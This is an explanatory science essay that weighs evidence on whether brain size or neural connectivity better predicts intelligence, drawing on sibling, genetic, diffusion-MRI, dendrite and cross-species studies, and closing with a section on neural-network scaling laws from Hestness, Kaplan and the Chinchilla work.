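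Early studies, including *Brain size does not predict general cognitive ability within families*, by Schoenemann, Budinger and colleagues, found no such tendency. But they had fewer than 100 participants, and samples that small usually miss a weak correlation. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, by Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019), found a within-family correlation of 0.18 between brain volume and intelligence among 1,022 people from the Human Connectome Project, an American brain-scanning study. In a second sample of 2,698 people from Minnesota, the within-family correlation between head circumference and intelligence was 0.19. Both figures are corrected for measurement error, which raises them. The UK Biobank's 0.276 also allows for error in the tests, so comparing them suggests, very roughly, that a third of the ordinary correlation reflects differences between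 families and the rest holds within them.

Siblings can still differ in illness, birth weight or experience, any of which might affect both the brain and test scores. Genetic studies partly avoid this problem. If larger brains raise intelligence, a genetic variant that enlarges the brain should also raise intelligence slightly. A variant that raises intelligence need not enlarge the brain, because it could work in another way, such as by altering how synapses change with experience. Lee and Morris (2025) describe results that fit this pattern. All 24 of the variants most strongly linked to brain volume affected intelligence in the same direction. Of the 243 variants most strongly linked to intelligence, only 151 (62 per cent) affected brain volume in the same direction, compared with the roughly half expected by chance.

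Lee and colleagues used years of education as a proxy for intelligence and found a similar asymmetry. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* estimates the genetic correlation between brain volume and intelligence at 0.24 and identifies 92 genes associated with both, mainly genes that help regulate cell growth. However, the perfect match for the 24 brain-volume variants weakened when larger studies added more variants. Lee and Morris suspect that volume is a proxy for something else, possibly the number of neurons in certain critical regions. If so, brain volume matters among people because larger brains usually have more neurons, which is much the same reason Herculano-Houzel gives for primates.

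Other genetic studies find effects in both directions between brain size and intelligence. They use Mendelian randomization, which treats the genetic variants people inherit as a natural experiment. If variants that raise one trait also raise another, the first trait may be a cause of the second. Chou, Fiecas and colleagues (2025), in *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence*, estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in the cortex's surface area raises intelligence by 0.13 standard deviations, and that an increase of one standard deviation in intelligence raises surface area by 0.31. *The bidirectional effects between cognitive ability and brain morphology* reports that higher cognitive ability in childhood appears to increase the volume of the space inside the skull by 0.40 standard deviations.

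Learning may help the cortex grow, as Chou and colleagues suggest, or many of the same genes may affect brain size and mental ability through separate pathways. The second explanation would violate the method's main assumption, that the chosen variants influence the second trait only through the first. The sibling results don't depend on that assumption, and they make it more likely than not that brain size has some effect on intelligence, though the strength of that effect is uncertain.

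The difference between the sexes shows that no fixed rule converts volume into intelligence. Men's brains are larger than women's by about 1.41 standard deviations on average, yet Cox and colleagues note that the sexes differ little or not at all in average intelligence. If the relationship that holds within each sex also held between them, men would score higher by about

0.26 × 1.41 × 15 ≈ 5.5 IQ points

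Some of men's extra brain volume is associated with their larger bodies, and women's brains may have other properties that compensate. Chou and colleagues found that women had a slightly thicker cortex. Counting neurons instead of measuring volume doesn't resolve the puzzle, since men also had more cortical neurons in stereological counts.

### Mapping the brain's wiring

Researchers trace the connections in a living brain by following the movement of water. In a bundle of parallel nerve fibres, water spreads more easily along the fibres than across them, and diffusion MRI, a form of scanning, picks up the difference. From such scans researchers commonly derive three measures of white matter:

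- **Streamline count.** A computer program starts at many points in the brain and moves step by step in the direction in which water spreads most easily. Each path it traces is a streamline, and the count for two regions is the number of streamlines that join them. It is not a count of axons, because it also depends on the size of the bundle and of the brain.
- **Fractional anisotropy.** This number, between 0 and 1, expresses how strongly water favours one direction. It is high where fibres are well aligned and insulated.
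- **Mean diffusivity.** This is how freely water moves, averaged over all directions. It tends to be higher where tissue has lost some of its structure, so lower values are usually better.

Colin Buchanan and colleagues, in *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome*, applied these measures to 38,824 people aged 26 to 84, most of them from the UK Biobank and the rest from two Scottish studies. They divided each brain into 85 regions and kept the 818 connections that appeared consistently in all three groups. They related g to properties of the whole network, such as the average strength of its connections and the length of the routes between regions. The median association was 0.18 for streamline count, 0.13 for fractional anisotropy and −0.08 for mean diffusivity. These figures are in standard deviations and can be read much like correlations.

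Connections associated with g were spread across the brain. Depending on the measure, between 40 and 53 per cent of connections had a statistically significant association with g, and most of these ran between different lobes on the same side of the brain. This is evidence against the idea that a few pathways make some people more intelligent than others.

Streamline count, which appears to offer the best evidence that connectivity matters, correlates 0.80 with total brain volume. When Buchanan and colleagues adjusted the counts for the volume of the connected regions, the average association between g and a region's local connections fell from 0.10 to 0.03. Most of the association between streamline count and intelligence was therefore tied to size.

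This drop has two possible explanations. A larger brain may hold more long-range fibres, and those fibres may help people reason. If so, size has its effect through wiring, and adjusting for volume removes a real benefit. Alternatively, the tracing program may simply find more streamlines where there is more tissue. Buchanan and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, but acknowledge that the correlation with volume inflated their results and that the adjustment has known flaws. Their data can't settle the question, because streamline count follows volume too closely to show what wiring does when volume stays the same. Under either explanation, streamline count gives little support to the claim that connectivity matters instead of size.

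Fractional anisotropy and mean diffusivity are fairer tests of that claim, since both correlate less than 0.10 with brain volume. Both have some association with g, so the quality of the fibres probably matters apart from brain volume, but the association is weaker than volume's. In the UK Biobank it was stronger in older people, especially for mean diffusivity, so it may partly reflect how well a brain has aged rather than how well it was originally connected.

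### Does the brain's activity follow its wiring?

Two people could have similar wiring and use it differently. Popp, Thiele and colleagues (2025), in *Structural-functional brain network coupling during cognitive demand reveals intelligence-relevant communication strategies*, looked for such differences in 764 people from the Human Connectome Project. From each person's map of fibres, they predicted which other regions each of 358 brain regions would communicate with most easily. They did this under several assumptions about how signals travel, such as always taking the shortest route or spreading out along every available path. They then compared the predictions with scans showing which regions' activity rose and fell together. A closer match meant higher coupling between structure and function.

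Averaged over the whole brain, coupling, or how closely brain activity follows the wiring, was unrelated to g at rest and in six of the seven tasks. The exception was a task in which people matched frightened and angry faces. The pattern of coupling across regions did predict g in the main sample of 532 people, with a correlation of 0.18 at rest and 0.25 during a working-memory task, but not during a task that only involved moving fingers, toes or tongue. Combining all seven tasks raised the correlation to 0.27, which accounts for about 7 per cent of the variance in g. Closer coupling went with higher scores in some regions and lower scores in others.

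Popp and colleagues tested their model on people they had left out when fitting it, so 0.27 is not merely the result of fitting noise. But the model did about as well as brain volume alone, even though it drew on hundreds of regions and seven tasks and could use, for each region, whichever assumption about signalling had worked best.

### Two studies of dendrites

None of these measures explains how a brain reasons. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) concluded that accounts of the mechanism are lacking. Two studies from 2018 examined dendrites, the neurons' input fibres, and their findings seem to contradict each other.

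Goriounova, Heyer and colleagues (2018), in *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence*, studied living tissue from 46 people having brain surgery for epilepsy or tumours. To reach the diseased area, surgeons had to remove a small block of healthy cortex, nearly always from the same part of the temporal lobe, at the side of the head. The researchers filled neurons with dye, reconstructed their dendrites and added up the length of the branches. Among the 25 patients with usable reconstructions, IQ had a correlation of 0.51 with total dendrite length and 0.46 with the number of branching points.

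They also made neurons fire repeatedly and measured how fast the voltage rose at the start of each electrical pulse, or spike. The first spike rose about equally fast in everyone. At 20 to 40 spikes a second, the rise slowed to 84 per cent of its initial speed in neurons from people with IQs above 100, and to 74 per cent in neurons from people with lower IQs. Computer simulations suggested that larger dendrites speed up the rise by drawing more current at the start of a spike, which lets the neuron time its spikes to faster changes in its input. The largest simulated neurons could follow inputs that varied 400 to 500 times a second, while smaller ones could follow only about 200.

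Genç, Fraenz and colleagues (2018), in *Diffusion markers of dendritic density and arborization in gray matter*, used diffusion MRI on two groups of healthy young adults, with 259 and 498 people. Their method estimates how much of the tissue consists of neurites (dendrites and axons) and how widely the neurites vary in direction. People who scored higher on a pattern-reasoning test tended to have a lower density of neurites in the cortex (correlations of −0.13 and −0.10 in the two groups) and less variation in neurite direction (−0.21 and −0.15). The researchers inferred that more intelligent people have sparser and more efficient circuits.

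Length and density are different quantities, so both results could be true. Suppose that one person's dendrites are 20 per cent longer than another's, but that there is also 30 per cent more tissue per neuron. Dendrite density would then be about 8 per cent lower in the first person, since 1.2 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.92. Lower density also doesn't imply fewer connections overall. High scorers in both of Genç and colleagues' groups tended to have a larger cortex, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.19, and a larger cortex with slightly sparser tissue can contain just as many neurites.

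The results on branching are harder to reconcile, because Genç and colleagues interpret a narrow spread of directions as a sign of less branching, while Goriounova and colleagues counted more branches in people with higher IQs. But the scan doesn't count branches, and a dendrite with many roughly parallel branches would have a low spread. Goriounova and colleagues also looked at only a few neurons from a single spot, while the scan measured everything in the cortex.

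The correlation of 0.51 is much larger, but it deserves less confidence. It comes from 72 neurons in 25 people, typically two per person, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.75. The study's 46 patients had an average IQ of about 90 and serious illnesses, although the researchers found no relationship between their medical history and their neurons. Goriounova and colleagues also linked longer dendrites to a thicker temporal cortex, and a thicker cortex to higher IQ, but in the 11,289 people studied by Chou and colleagues, test scores were clearly related to surface area and hardly related at all to average thickness.

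If the result holds up, it reflects size as much as design. A longer dendrite has room for more synapses, so a person with longer dendrites may have more connections as well as faster neurons.

### Is connectivity a better predictor than size?

Cox and colleagues compared brain size and fibre quality directly by putting both into the same statistical model, using UK Biobank data. Taken alone, the two measures of fibre quality, fractional anisotropy and mean diffusivity, had associations with g of 0.090 and −0.066. Once the model included grey- and white-matter volumes and visible white-matter damage, these shrank to −0.003 and −0.037, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Grey-matter volume still had an association of 0.201.

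The full model accounted for about 6 per cent of the differences in g, no more than total brain volume alone. Among participants over 63, it accounted for 13.6 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent for volume alone. Fibre quality and damage are thus more useful for predicting older people's scores, which again suggests that these measures partly reflect ageing.

Whole-brain averages might obscure differences between particular connections. Buchanan and colleagues therefore weighted each of 818 connections by its association with g, added up the results and tested the total on 18,642 people they had set aside. The total's correlation with g was about 0.26 using streamline counts and lower using the other two measures. The 0.26 correlation is higher than that of any whole-brain average but no higher than that of volume.

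| Measure | Source | People | Association with g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain volume, pooled healthy samples | Pietschnig and colleagues | 23,403 | 0.24 |
| Brain volume, UK Biobank | Cox and colleagues | 18,426 | 0.28 |
| Streamline count, whole brain | Buchanan and colleagues | 20,182 | 0.18 |
| Fractional anisotropy, whole brain | Buchanan and colleagues | 20,182 | 0.13 |
| Mean diffusivity, whole brain | Buchanan and colleagues | 20,182 | −0.08 |
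| Streamline counts, 818 connections combined | Buchanan and colleagues | 18,642 | 0.26 |
| Match between wiring and activity, all tasks | Popp and colleagues | 532 | 0.27 |

Small differences between these figures mean little, because the studies used different tests and different ways of allowing for error. Among humans, no measure of connectivity clearly predicts intelligence better than brain volume does, and the one that comes closest in a large sample, streamline count, is largely a measure of volume itself. Each of these measures, including volume, leaves more than 90 per cent of the differences in g unexplained, so the evidence doesn't show that size is decisive either.

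Much of what matters for intelligence may be too small for brain scanners to detect. The UK Biobank's diffusion scans divide the brain into cubes 2 millimetres across. A cube of cortex that size contains about two billion synapses, at the density measured in primates. The scan can't show how many there are, how strong they are or which neurons they connect.

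## How do wiring, neuron type and signal speed limit a growing brain?

As a brain grows, it can't keep all its neurons equally well connected. Every new neuron is one more that all the others could connect to, and every connection takes up space, uses energy and delays the signals it carries. Some researchers have concluded that these constraints set a maximum useful size for a brain.

### Why larger cortices are sparser

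Karbowski (2014), in *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, works out how quickly connections thin out as a cortex grows. The argument uses three numbers: the volume of the cortex (V), the number of neurons in it (N) and the average number of synapses per neuron (M). The probability that one neuron connects to another is roughly

p = M ÷ N

Two observations show how p changes with volume. The number of synapses per cubic centimetre is about the same in large and small cortices. The number of neurons per cubic centimetre falls as the cortex grows, in proportion to V^−α, where α differs between orders of mammals. Synapses per neuron are the first density divided by the second, so M grows as V^α. The number of neurons is density times volume, so N grows as V^(1−α). Therefore

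p ∝ V^α ÷ V^(1−α) = V^(2α−1)

Karbowski uses α = 0.37 for rodents and α = 0.12 for primates, which gives these changes when the cortex doubles in volume:

| Quantity | Rodents | Primates |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons (N) | × 1.55 | × 1.84 |
| Synapses per neuron (M) | × 1.29 | × 1.09 |
| Probability of connection (p) | × 0.84 | × 0.59 |

The probability falls faster in primates because their neurons stay small, which leaves each one little extra room for synapses. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* gives an exponent of 0.92 for primate grey matter, which would lower p further, to about 0.44. The dense packing that seems to give primates their advantage therefore also makes their cortices more sparsely connected. If intelligence depended on the share of other neurons that each neuron can reach, primates would lose more than rodents as their brains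 grew.

Karbowski estimates p at 7 in 10,000 for a mouse and about 1 in a million for a person, a difference he puts at roughly 1,000-fold. His unrounded inputs, which include 30,000 synapses per human neuron, give a little under 500-fold. Using the BioNumbers figure of 7,000 synapses per neuron instead would give 2,000-fold. Synapse density is also constant only on average. It shows no trend with brain size among the eight species he compares, but it is more than three times as high in the mouse as in the human.

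Connections between whole areas of the cortex thin out much less as brains grow. Karbowski estimates that an average area connects directly to 30 per cent of the others in a mouse and 8 per cent in a person. Anatomical studies found 27 per cent in cats and 15 per cent in macaques. In brains of any size, a signal from one area to another typically passes through only one other area.

### Why not connect everything?

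Signals take longer to cross a large brain because they have further to travel. An elephant's brain is about five million times the size of a honeybee's, and signals take more than 100 times as long to cross it, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011). Extra wiring adds to the delay by pushing neurons further apart.

Wen and Chklovskii (2005), in *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, estimated the signal delay in a network where every neuron connects to every other. A network of n neurons would need about n² synapses. If these take up a fixed fraction of the space, the network's volume grows as n² and its width as the cube root of that, n^(2/3). The delay grows in proportion to the width, so 1,000 times as many neurons means 100 times the delay. They estimated a delay of about 50 milliseconds for a mouse's cortex wired this way and several seconds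 for a person's. Keeping the delay near one millisecond would limit the network to about 10,000 neurons, roughly as many as in a cortical column, a small cylinder of cortex.

Thicker fibres carry signals faster, but beyond a certain point they take up so much room that the longer distances cancel the gain. Wen and Chklovskii propose a layout in which neurons connect densely to their neighbours and most send one long axon to a distant group, which resembles what anatomists see. With this layout, the average long-distance delay is about 0.6 milliseconds in a mouse and 20 milliseconds in a person. These estimates are reliable only to within a factor of about ten, but even so, connecting every neuron to every other would be far slower.

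The same model could explain why brains separate white matter from grey. Long, thick, fast axons running between neighbouring neurons would push those neurons apart and slow local signals. Bundling the long axons elsewhere avoids this.

The bundles take up a growing share of the brain. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, reports how tissue volumes grow with brain volume in anthropoid primates (monkeys, apes and people):

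white matter ∝ (brain volume)^1.241

grey matter ∝ (brain volume)^0.985

When the brain doubles in volume, white matter grows 2.4-fold and grey matter not quite twofold. White matter makes up 9 per cent of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35 per cent of a human's. According to Hofman's curve, it would make up half of a 3,000-cubic-centimetre brain.

The trend extends beyond primates. In *Relation of connectome topology to brain volume across 103 mammalian species*, Puxeddu, Faskowitz and colleagues (2024) found that white matter grows as the 1.16 power of grey matter. For Hofman's primates, the exponent is about 1.26 (1.241 ÷ 0.985).

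### Speed, energy and noise

Most axons in the grey matter lack myelin, the fatty insulation that speeds up signals in the white matter. Without it, speed grows only with the square root of an axon's diameter:

speed ∝ √diameter

Doubling the diameter of an unmyelinated axon makes its signals about 40 per cent faster but also doubles the energy it uses. Doubling the speed takes an axon four times as thick, which Karbowski expects to quadruple the energy use of grey matter if nothing else changes. Myelinated axons gain more speed from the same increase in thickness, because their speed is nearly proportional to their diameter, but they still take up space.

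In the human cortex, communication already accounts for about 80 per cent of energy consumption, Scientific American reports. Neurons in larger brains seem to fire less often, which saves energy. Energy use per cortical neuron is about the same in all the mammals studied, although neurons in larger brains tend to have longer fibres to maintain. Karbowski used energy data, not recordings of neurons, to estimate that average firing rates fall as the 0.15 power of cortical volume. At that rate, neurons in a cortex 100 times larger would fire about half as often.

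Heat is a fairly weak constraint because blood carries it away. Karbowski calculates that axons and dendrites would have to be about ten times thinner before they heated the cortex to a damaging 43 or 44°C. But blood supply limits the energy available to the brain, because capillaries can deliver only so much, and adding more capillaries leaves less room for neurons.

Thinner axons would save space and energy, but they are more prone to false pulses. A neuron produces electrical pulses by opening ion channels, protein pores that let charged atoms through. Thermal vibration also makes individual channels open and close at random. One accidental opening hardly matters in a thick axon because there are so many other channels, but it can set off a false pulse in a very thin one.

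The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that axons become too noisy to be useful when their diameter shrinks to about 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest axons in the brain probably produce about six accidental pulses a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. Axons in the grey matter are typically 200 to 300 nanometres across, so evolution can't make them much thinner.

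### Modules and folds

A larger brain can reduce the number of its connections if its neurons are grouped into modules, with dense connections inside each module and sparse connections between them. If 100 units each send a connection to every other, there are 100 × 99 = 9,900 connections. Ten modules of ten units need 900 connections inside the modules and, with one from each module to every other, 90 between them, for a total of 990. However, many signals then need an extra step or two.

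Hofman estimates that each module in the human cortex connects to about 1,000 others, and that a signal needs about two steps to travel between modules. Puxeddu and colleagues found that larger brains have denser, more compact modules, and that more of their longest connections run between modules.

Larger brains also have more distinct cortical areas and divide more tasks between the left and right hemispheres. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi argues that this specialisation, often taken as a sign of intelligence, is mostly a way of coping with the connection problem and doesn't indicate whether a brain is smarter. If he is right, some of what looks like superior architecture in large brains is a consequence of their size.

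The need to limit long fibres may not be the only reason for sparser wiring. *Conserved and specialized features of thalamocortical wiring revealed by single-cell projection mapping* (2026) traced fibres from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, in mice and marmosets. Individual marmoset neurons connected to a more selective set of places in the cortex than mouse neurons did. These fibres are fairly short and occupy little of the white matter, so white matter growth alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

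Folding fits a larger cortex into the skull and shortens connections by bringing regions closer together. If a mouse's brain grew to human volume without changing shape, its cortex would have a surface of about 480 square centimetres, compared with about 2,000 in a person. One hypothesis is that tension in the white matter's fibres pulls the cortex into folds, but researchers don't fully understand the mechanism.

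Folding has a limit too, because fibres must enter each fold through an opening at its base, and these openings narrow as the number of folds increases. Hofman describes a model by Prothero and Sundsten in which the total area of the openings reaches a maximum in a brain of 2,800 cubic centimetres. Beyond that size, the cortex would still gain surface but have less room for the fibres that connect it to the rest of the brain.

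### Does capacity peak at 3,500 cubic centimetres?

Hofman argues that a human-like brain would reach its maximum processing capacity at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times its present size. His argument has four steps:

1. In anthropoid primates, the volumes of grey and white matter follow brain volume closely, so one can predict both for a brain larger than any living primate's.
2. Because white matter grows disproportionately, the cortex, including its white matter, takes up an increasing share of the brain.
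3. Subtracting the predicted cortex from the whole leaves the volume available for everything else, including the cerebellum and brain stem. This subcortical volume rises to a maximum of 366 cubic centimetres in a brain of 3,575 cubic centimetres, then shrinks. At about 8,750 cubic centimetres, no room remains for it.
4. A brain beyond the first of these sizes would integrate information less well despite having more cortical neurons, so its processing capacity would stop improving.

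The first three steps extrapolate from measured volumes, but the fourth is a conjecture. The volume of the subcortical parts peaks, and Hofman gives no measurement linking that volume to processing capacity. Even if a larger brain used each cubic centimetre less efficiently, its total capacity could keep rising, only more slowly.

The extrapolation is also fragile, because the subcortical volume is a small difference between two large numbers. Hofman gives the white-matter exponent as 1.241 ± 0.020. If the grey-matter fit stays the same and white matter still makes up 22 per cent of a 100-cubic-centimetre brain, as on his curve, an exponent of 1.221 moves the peak to about 5,400 cubic centimetres, and one of 1.261 moves it to about 2,500. The same curve predicts about 42 per cent white matter for a brain of human size, well above the 35 per cent he reports for humans. If humans already fall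 below the curve, the peak may be at a larger brain size than he suggests.

Hofman's model depends most on the assumption that the brain's design stays the same. He acknowledges this and allows that new structures could evolve. Elephants and the largest whales have brains that exceed one or both of the model's limits, yet their subcortical regions still work, so the limits could apply only to brains built like a primate's.

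In a 1995 model, Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick varied how densely neurons connect and how fast axons carry signals, and placed the optimum at about twice the present human brain volume. By their estimate, our brains are already within 20 to 30 per cent of the best possible processing ability. Doubling brain volume would therefore bring only a small gain, and the estimate assumes that the brain keeps its human design. Laughlin doubts that there is a hard limit and expects diminishing returns, which fits the evidence on wiring requirements better than a precise maximum.

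### Can a circuit have too many synapses?

Synapses are unreliable, so adding more of them can make learning harder even if there is plenty of room. *Fundamental bounds on learning performance in neural circuits*, a theoretical study by Raman, Perez Rotondo and O'Leary (2019), shows how a circuit's size affects its learning when each synapse adds some unavoidable noise.

At first, extra connections help, even when the task doesn't require them. One way to picture this is that a larger circuit has more combinations of synapse strengths that work, so it can reach one more easily. But every extra synapse also adds its own random noise. If the noise from each synapse is independent and equally large, a circuit with four times as many synapses has twice the total noise (√4 = 2). Past some size, the harm from noise outweighs the benefit of the extra connections.

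The best size for a neural circuit depends on the task and on how noisy the synapses are. According to the University of Cambridge's *Does a bigger brain make you smarter?*, both learning and performance get worse above that size. The paper's model shows that an optimum can exist, but not how close any real circuit is to one.

The optimum also applies to a circuit learning a task, not to a whole brain. According to the published version, a large circuit can use its connections to produce more complex behaviour instead of learning simple behaviour faster. A brain could also add circuits without enlarging each one. The result is therefore a stronger reason to expect modules in large brains than to expect large brains to be less intelligent.

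### Are better-connected species more intelligent?

If overall connectivity made a species intelligent, human brains should be better connected than those of mice or cattle. Yaniv Assaf, who led a test of this idea with Yossi Yovel at Tel Aviv University, says many scientists had assumed that they are. For *Conservation of brain connectivity and wiring across the mammalian class* (2020), their group used diffusion MRI to reconstruct the brain networks of 123 mammalian species, from small bats to dolphins.

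Tel Aviv University's *MRI scan of the brains of 130 species of mammals* (2020) measured connectivity by the number of steps a message needs to get from one place in the brain's network to another. It found that overall connectivity was about the same across mammals, including humans, and so were the resources needed for the wiring. Species with fewer connections between the hemispheres had better connections within each one, and individuals of the same species differed in a similar way.

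This does not contradict the steep fall in p, because the two results describe different levels. *A connectomics-based taxonomy of mammals* (Suarez, Yovel and colleagues, 2022) used the same collection of scans and divided every brain into 200 regions, regardless of its size. In the version of the collection that Puxeddu and colleagues analysed, brain volumes range from 0.08 to about 1,600 cubic centimetres, so the average region is 0.4 cubic millimetres in the smallest brain and 8 cubic centimetres in the largest. Two regions can be directly linked in both brains even though, in the larger one, a neuron in one region reaches a far smaller share of the neurons in the other. The steps are therefore links between regions, although Tel Aviv University describes them as synapses.

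Large and small brains can be arranged differently even when their overall connectivity is similar. Puxeddu and colleagues found that distance hampers communication more in larger brains. Smaller brains are relatively better at sending signals along the shortest route, while larger ones are better at spreading signals along many routes at once. Suarez and colleagues found that global features of the network are similar across mammals, while the local pattern of connections differs more between orders.

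None of these studies tested how well the animals solved problems. But if people and mice have similar overall connectivity between brain regions, that connectivity can't explain the difference in their abilities. Local wiring, or connections too fine for a scanner to detect, could still explain it.

### Are human neurons different?

Neurons with the same number of connections may also differ in what they compute. In 2021, Beaulieu-Laroche, Brown and colleagues compared ten mammalian species, from the Etruscan shrew to humans, whose brains vary 14,000-fold in size. They measured ion channels in pyramidal neurons from layer 5 of the cortex, which are large cells that send signals out of the cortex.

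Werbos and Wack (2026), in *Beyond scaling*, summarise the result as a rule that species with larger neurons have more channels per unit of membrane. A dendrite that is twice as thick has half as much membrane for its volume, so its membrane needs twice the density of channels to have as many per unit of volume. Across nine species, channel density rose with neuron size by enough to keep the cortex's capacity to carry current about the same per cubic millimetre.

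Human neurons were the exception, with far fewer potassium and HCN channels than the rule predicts. These channels help set a neuron's resting voltage and affect how its dendrites combine signals. An earlier study by Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues found that the branches of human dendrites are also more electrically separate, so a branch can respond to its inputs partly independently of the cell body. One human neuron may therefore do work that would take several neurons in another species, but this is an inference from its electrical behaviour and doesn't show that the difference makes people more intelligent.

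Macaques and mice both follow the rule, but by Karbowski's figures a macaque's visual cortex uses a little over half as much energy for its volume as a mouse's. This casts doubt on Werbos and Wack's further conclusion that the rule fixes how much energy computation uses per cubic millimetre in the other nine species. The number of channels limits how much current can flow, but energy use also depends on how often neurons are active.

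### Reorganisation instead of enlargement

Werbos and Wack use the human exception in a broader theory of four brain architectures: rodent, primate, human and cetacean (whales and dolphins). They argue that no lineage reached a higher level by adding more of what it already had. In their view, the brain learns by sending signals about errors and outcomes back through its circuits, and each architecture organises and provides the resources for that feedback differently.

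| Level | What researchers have measured | What Werbos and Wack infer |
|---|---|---|
| Rodent | Six-layered cortex; neurons that follow the channel rule | Animals learn only from their own experience |
| Primate | Mirror neurons in macaques, which fire when the animal acts and when it watches another act | Animals can learn by watching others |
| Human | Low channel density; electrically separate dendritic branches | Energy saved in neurons pays for long-range wiring |
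| Cetacean | A cortex without layer IV, the main input layer in land mammals | A fourth architecture, beyond the human one |

The evidence for the feedback mechanism is limited. In recordings that Werbos helped analyse, neurons fired in cycles of about 153 milliseconds, and the second half of each cycle resembled the first half in reverse more than a repeat of it. Werbos and Wack take this as consistent with a forward computation followed by a backward correction, but they say the finding still needs to be replicated across cortical areas and species.

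They write only that the energy savings "may be" reinvested in white matter. As evidence, they note that white matter has about 77 per cent of the volume of grey matter in middle-aged people. But they also report a figure approaching 80 per cent for elephants and whales, so a high proportion may simply be typical of large brains. Hofman's curve even predicts more white matter for a primate brain of human size than people have.

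Comparing living groups of animals can't establish how one level gave rise to the next, because primates did not evolve from rodents, nor whales from humans. The cetacean level also relies partly on the disputed count of 37 billion cortical neurons in the pilot whale. Werbos and Wack acknowledge that nobody has recorded a cetacean's brain activity during complex behaviour.

Reorganisation and enlargement happened together in the human lineage, as the volume inside the skull roughly tripled over about 2.5 million years. Low channel density might have made a larger brain possible, improved each neuron, or both. Werbos and Wack say they rank architectures, not cognition, so their four levels, even if right, don't show that reorganisation raised intelligence more than size did.

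### Which limits apply only to living tissue?

Several of these limits come from the materials of a brain. Axons carry signals far more slowly than the wires in a computer, and ion channels make very thin axons unreliable. Blood vessels must deliver energy to every part of the cortex, and the cortex shares the skull with the brain stem and cerebellum. An artificial network has no axons, blood vessels or skull. Its parameters also stay fixed after training unless someone changes them, so the noise in Raman and O'Leary's model need not build up as the network grows.

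Other constraints have counterparts in machines. In any network, the number of possible connections grows roughly as the square of the number of units, and sending information takes time and energy in any physical device. Miniaturisation also causes noise in electronics. In 2011, when the latest transistors measured 22 nanometres, an article in Scientific American reported the expectation that at about 10 nanometres, a single misplaced boron atom could make a transistor behave unpredictably.

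Werbos and Wack compare the resources white matter requires to the computation required for attention in transformers, which grows with the square of the number of tokens if every token attends to every other. The comparison holds only partly, because the squared quantity is the length of the text, not the number of parameters, so a developer can enlarge a model without lengthening the text it processes. Developers can also replace full attention with a method that needs less computation, whereas evolution has to modify existing neurons.

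## How much does a neural network gain from more parameters and more data?

Since 2017, several groups have built the same network in many sizes, trained the versions on different amounts of data and measured how their errors changed. The results are regular enough to express as formulas.

### The first scaling laws

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, used about 50 years of computing time on graphics chips to study translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. They trained networks on larger and larger portions of a dataset, roughly doubling the amount at each step, and searched for the best network size each time. In all four fields, error fell as a power of the amount of data:

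error ∝ (amount of data)^−β

Under such a power law, multiplying the data by ten cuts the error by the same proportion each time. In translation the exponent β was about 0.128, so ten times the data removed about a quarter of the error (10^−0.128 ≈ 0.74). Earlier theories had mostly predicted an exponent of 0.5 or 1, in which case ten times the data would have removed 68 or 90 per cent.

When Hestness and colleagues trained a translation network of fixed size on more data, its error followed a curve that levelled off, which they attributed to the network running out of capacity. To keep reducing the error, they had to enlarge the network too, though more slowly than the data. They also found that better designs lowered the curve without making it steeper, but later experiments have partly contradicted this.

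Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, studied transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, training them on up to 23 billion tokens. When data was plentiful, loss depended on the number of parameters like this:

loss ∝ (parameters)^−0.076

Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5 per cent. At that rate, halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. But the trend held over a million-fold range of sizes, with no sign of levelling off.

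The network's shape mattered much less than its size. A wide transformer with 6 layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of a narrower one with 48 layers and a similar number of parameters. This counts against the claim that arrangement matters more than the number of connections. But both networks were transformers, so the comparison tests only one kind of rearrangement.

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide additional compute between model size and training data. With ten times the compute, they advised making the model 5.5 times larger and training it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice and built much larger models without adding much data. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Gopher, with 280 billion, both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

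### Chinchilla corrects the balance

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that these models were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. They trained more than 400 transformers with up to 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they fixed the total compute and varied the model's size, so larger models were trained on less text. The loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because small models lacked capacity and large ones used up the compute before they had processed enough text.

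As compute increased, the model size and amount of training text that gave the lowest loss grew in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a model should therefore have about 3.2 times as many parameters and train on about 3.2 times as many tokens (√10 ≈ 3.2). The best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two.

To test the prediction, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. It had a quarter as many parameters (70 billion) and was trained on more than four times as much text (1.4 trillion tokens). On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 per cent correctly and Gopher 60.0 per cent. Chinchilla also beat Gopher on 58 of 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another benchmark.

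Chinchilla also used a better training algorithm and a slightly different mix of text, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effects of model size and amount of data. Because it trained on four times as much text, it was also more likely to have seen some of the test material. Still, with a quarter of the parameters, it outperformed the larger model on almost every test.

The two groups' advice differed partly because of how they ran their experiments. During training, developers gradually reduce the size of each adjustment to the parameters. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule of reductions for all their models, however much text they trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that this distorts estimates of how much additional data helps, because a model measured partway through a long schedule does worse than one whose schedule fits a shorter run. Most of Kaplan's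 models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's.

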